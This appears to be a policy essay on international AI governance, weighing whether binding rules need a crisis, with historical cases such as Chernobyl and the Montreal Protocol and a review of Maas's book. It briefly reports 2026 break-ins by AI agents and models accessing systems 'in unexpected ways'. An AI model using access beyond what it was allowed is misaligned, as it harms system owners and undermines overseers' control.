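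Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when the governments would negotiate them. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

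The two governments have published no requirements for companies. The military understanding covers what armies do, and it is weaker than Anthropic's own limit on autonomous killing, because Bessent's wording might allow such killing once a human had approved the operation. The guardrails could require more of developers, but nobody outside the two governments can know yet.

### Do binding rules have to follow a disaster?

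Chatham House considers binding rules on many aspects of AI nearly impossible at present, and argues that rapid progress may be feasible only once inaction becomes too harmful. A crisis forces governments to decide quickly and makes it harder for any of them to block an agreement. It might be a chain of AI failures that freezes financial markets, an autonomous weapon that provokes deadly retaliation, or the discovery that people have less control over a model than they assumed.

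Chernobyl is good evidence that a crisis can lead governments to agree. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions at the IAEA. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that might affect them, and the other helps countries get emergency assistance.

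They moved that fast partly because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects, in 1984 and 1985. Rules to prevent accidents took much longer than the duty to warn neighbours. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. Its duties are fairly weak, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports.

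The 2008 financial crisis also led to fast cooperation. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, collapsed in September 2008, and by the end of 2010 regulators had agreed on the Basel III standards. These raised the minimum that banks must hold in their safest form of capital from 2 to 4.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets, and added a buffer of 2.5 percent. But Basel III is not a treaty, and it doesn't bind banks until national regulators apply it. It is therefore good evidence that crises lead to coordination, but weaker evidence that they lead to binding international law.

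Chesterman also believes that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. He notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, and he traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and the taboo on chemical weapons to the trenches of the First World War. But the IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and the treaty that allows inspections of chemical plants came into force 82 years after the first large gas attack at Ypres. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet members of the World Health Organization took until 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, without the United States. With delays this long, the theory does little to help predict when governments will act on AI.

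The Montreal Protocol is the main counterexample. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published evidence of a hole in the ozone over Antarctica. They agreed on the protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still working out what had caused the hole. A supporter of Chatham House's view could call the ozone hole a crisis, and it did frighten people. But it was a scientific finding, and governments acted on it decades before the worst of the skin cancers they feared.

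AI has some of the same advantages as the ozone case, since a few companies make the most dangerous products. However, a developer told to stop training frontier models has no obvious substitute to sell, whereas DuPont could expect to sell substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons. Experts also disagree far more about AI than they did about ozone. Chesterman contrasts both cases with climate change, where governments have struggled to act despite fairly clear scientific agreement.

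Governments have acted early on some weapons too. In 1995 they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before such weapons had come into general use. Few armies had to give up much under the ban. This suggests that governments could agree on AI rules before a disaster if the rules demand little of them, as a duty to report incidents would. A limit on the size of training runs would be harder to agree on, because the United States and China would have to give up a great deal.

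Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI risk firm Gladstone AI, expect an "AI Chernobyl" before governments agree. In an interview with Shapira, published as *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris imagined a month-long power failure that kills two million people. He thinks Trump would then deal directly with Xi, because a treaty would need the Senate's approval. But he also says we don't yet have the technology to check confidently whether China had stopped. The two leaders might therefore agree to a pause within days without a reliable way to verify it.

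A crisis could also make agreement harder. If an AI system shut down an American power grid, many Americans would suspect China, and both governments might speed up their own programmes. Hiroshima made Stalin more determined to get a bomb. If the disaster came from a published model, copies would have spread before governments began negotiating.

Chatham House does not recommend waiting. It warns that crises often produce governance, but that this governance is not reliably good and depends heavily on earlier preparation. The IAEA's guidelines before Chernobyl are a good example. For AI, governments could agree now on what an incident report must contain, even if they are not ready to accept limits.

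### Did the incidents of 2026 move any government?

The summer's break-ins by AI agents were much milder than the crises Chatham House describes, and they changed policy only modestly. Australia, whose own website was a target, went furthest by planning a regulator and possibly a new criminal offence. Finland and Norway cited such failures when they launched their non-binding call for control of frontier AI.

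The United States also acted, though not by making law. On 3 December officials met the six companies that had signed the White House Accord, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates they set. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a committee of each company's board will aim to meet by then to review compliance. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as some did over the summer.

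It is hard to say how much of this the break-ins caused. Mythos Preview had already alarmed governments in April, and Chesterman says cybersecurity concerns led the administration to set up voluntary scrutiny of models before release. KJZZ reports that Trump announced the joint guardrails amid growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The break-ins probably sped up measures that companies were already willing to accept.

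No government has accepted a new international legal duty because of them, as Chatham House would predict. But Australia needed only an incident on its own territory, not a global catastrophe, to start writing its own law. A disaster may therefore have to hurt the United States or China directly before either changes its mind about binding rules, and one that mainly hurt Kenya might change little.

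### Can good design make up for a lack of power?

Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, is more hopeful. In his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), he rejects the view that AI's future is too uncertain or too inevitable for people to make meaningful choices about it. He examines a regime complex, in which several institutions have overlapping jobs and none is in charge, and does not offer a single blueprint.

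Chesterman, reviewing the book, accepts that such overlap lets institutions experiment and learn from one another, and suits a world with many centres of power. He also grants that non-binding commitments can be worthwhile. Human rights law, for example, began with many countries making promises that demanded little of them.

Chesterman's main criticism is that the design of institutions cannot be separated from who holds power. He found the word "we" more than 400 times in the book, and asks who "we" are. Governments can control markets and chips, while companies decide what to build and when to release it, and perhaps neither wants to use its power for a common purpose. Maas mostly treats companies as participants in state-run institutions. Chesterman thinks this misses the biggest obstacle, the shift of power into private hands. He cites the Global Digital Compact, in which governments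 committed to bringing their own laws into line with human rights but only "called on" technology companies to respect those rights.

Chesterman is right that a better-designed institution would not make Washington join it, but Maas's approach is suited to cases where Washington refuses. If everything depended on one UN treaty, the American veto in the Security Council and the lack of consensus elsewhere might prevent any arrangement at all. With several overlapping arrangements, the EU can enforce its own law, Canada can sign the Paris Declaration, and the United States and China can set up their channel without waiting for anyone else.

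The drawback of an overlapping system is that companies can choose the arrangements they like. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord but not the Paris text. They have less choice about the EU's AI Act, because the EU controls access to its market. Governments that want to strengthen this system should therefore start with what they control. The Dutch government could do more by attaching conditions to exports of ASML's chipmaking machines than by endorsing another declaration, though it would have to be willing to anger the United States, China or both.
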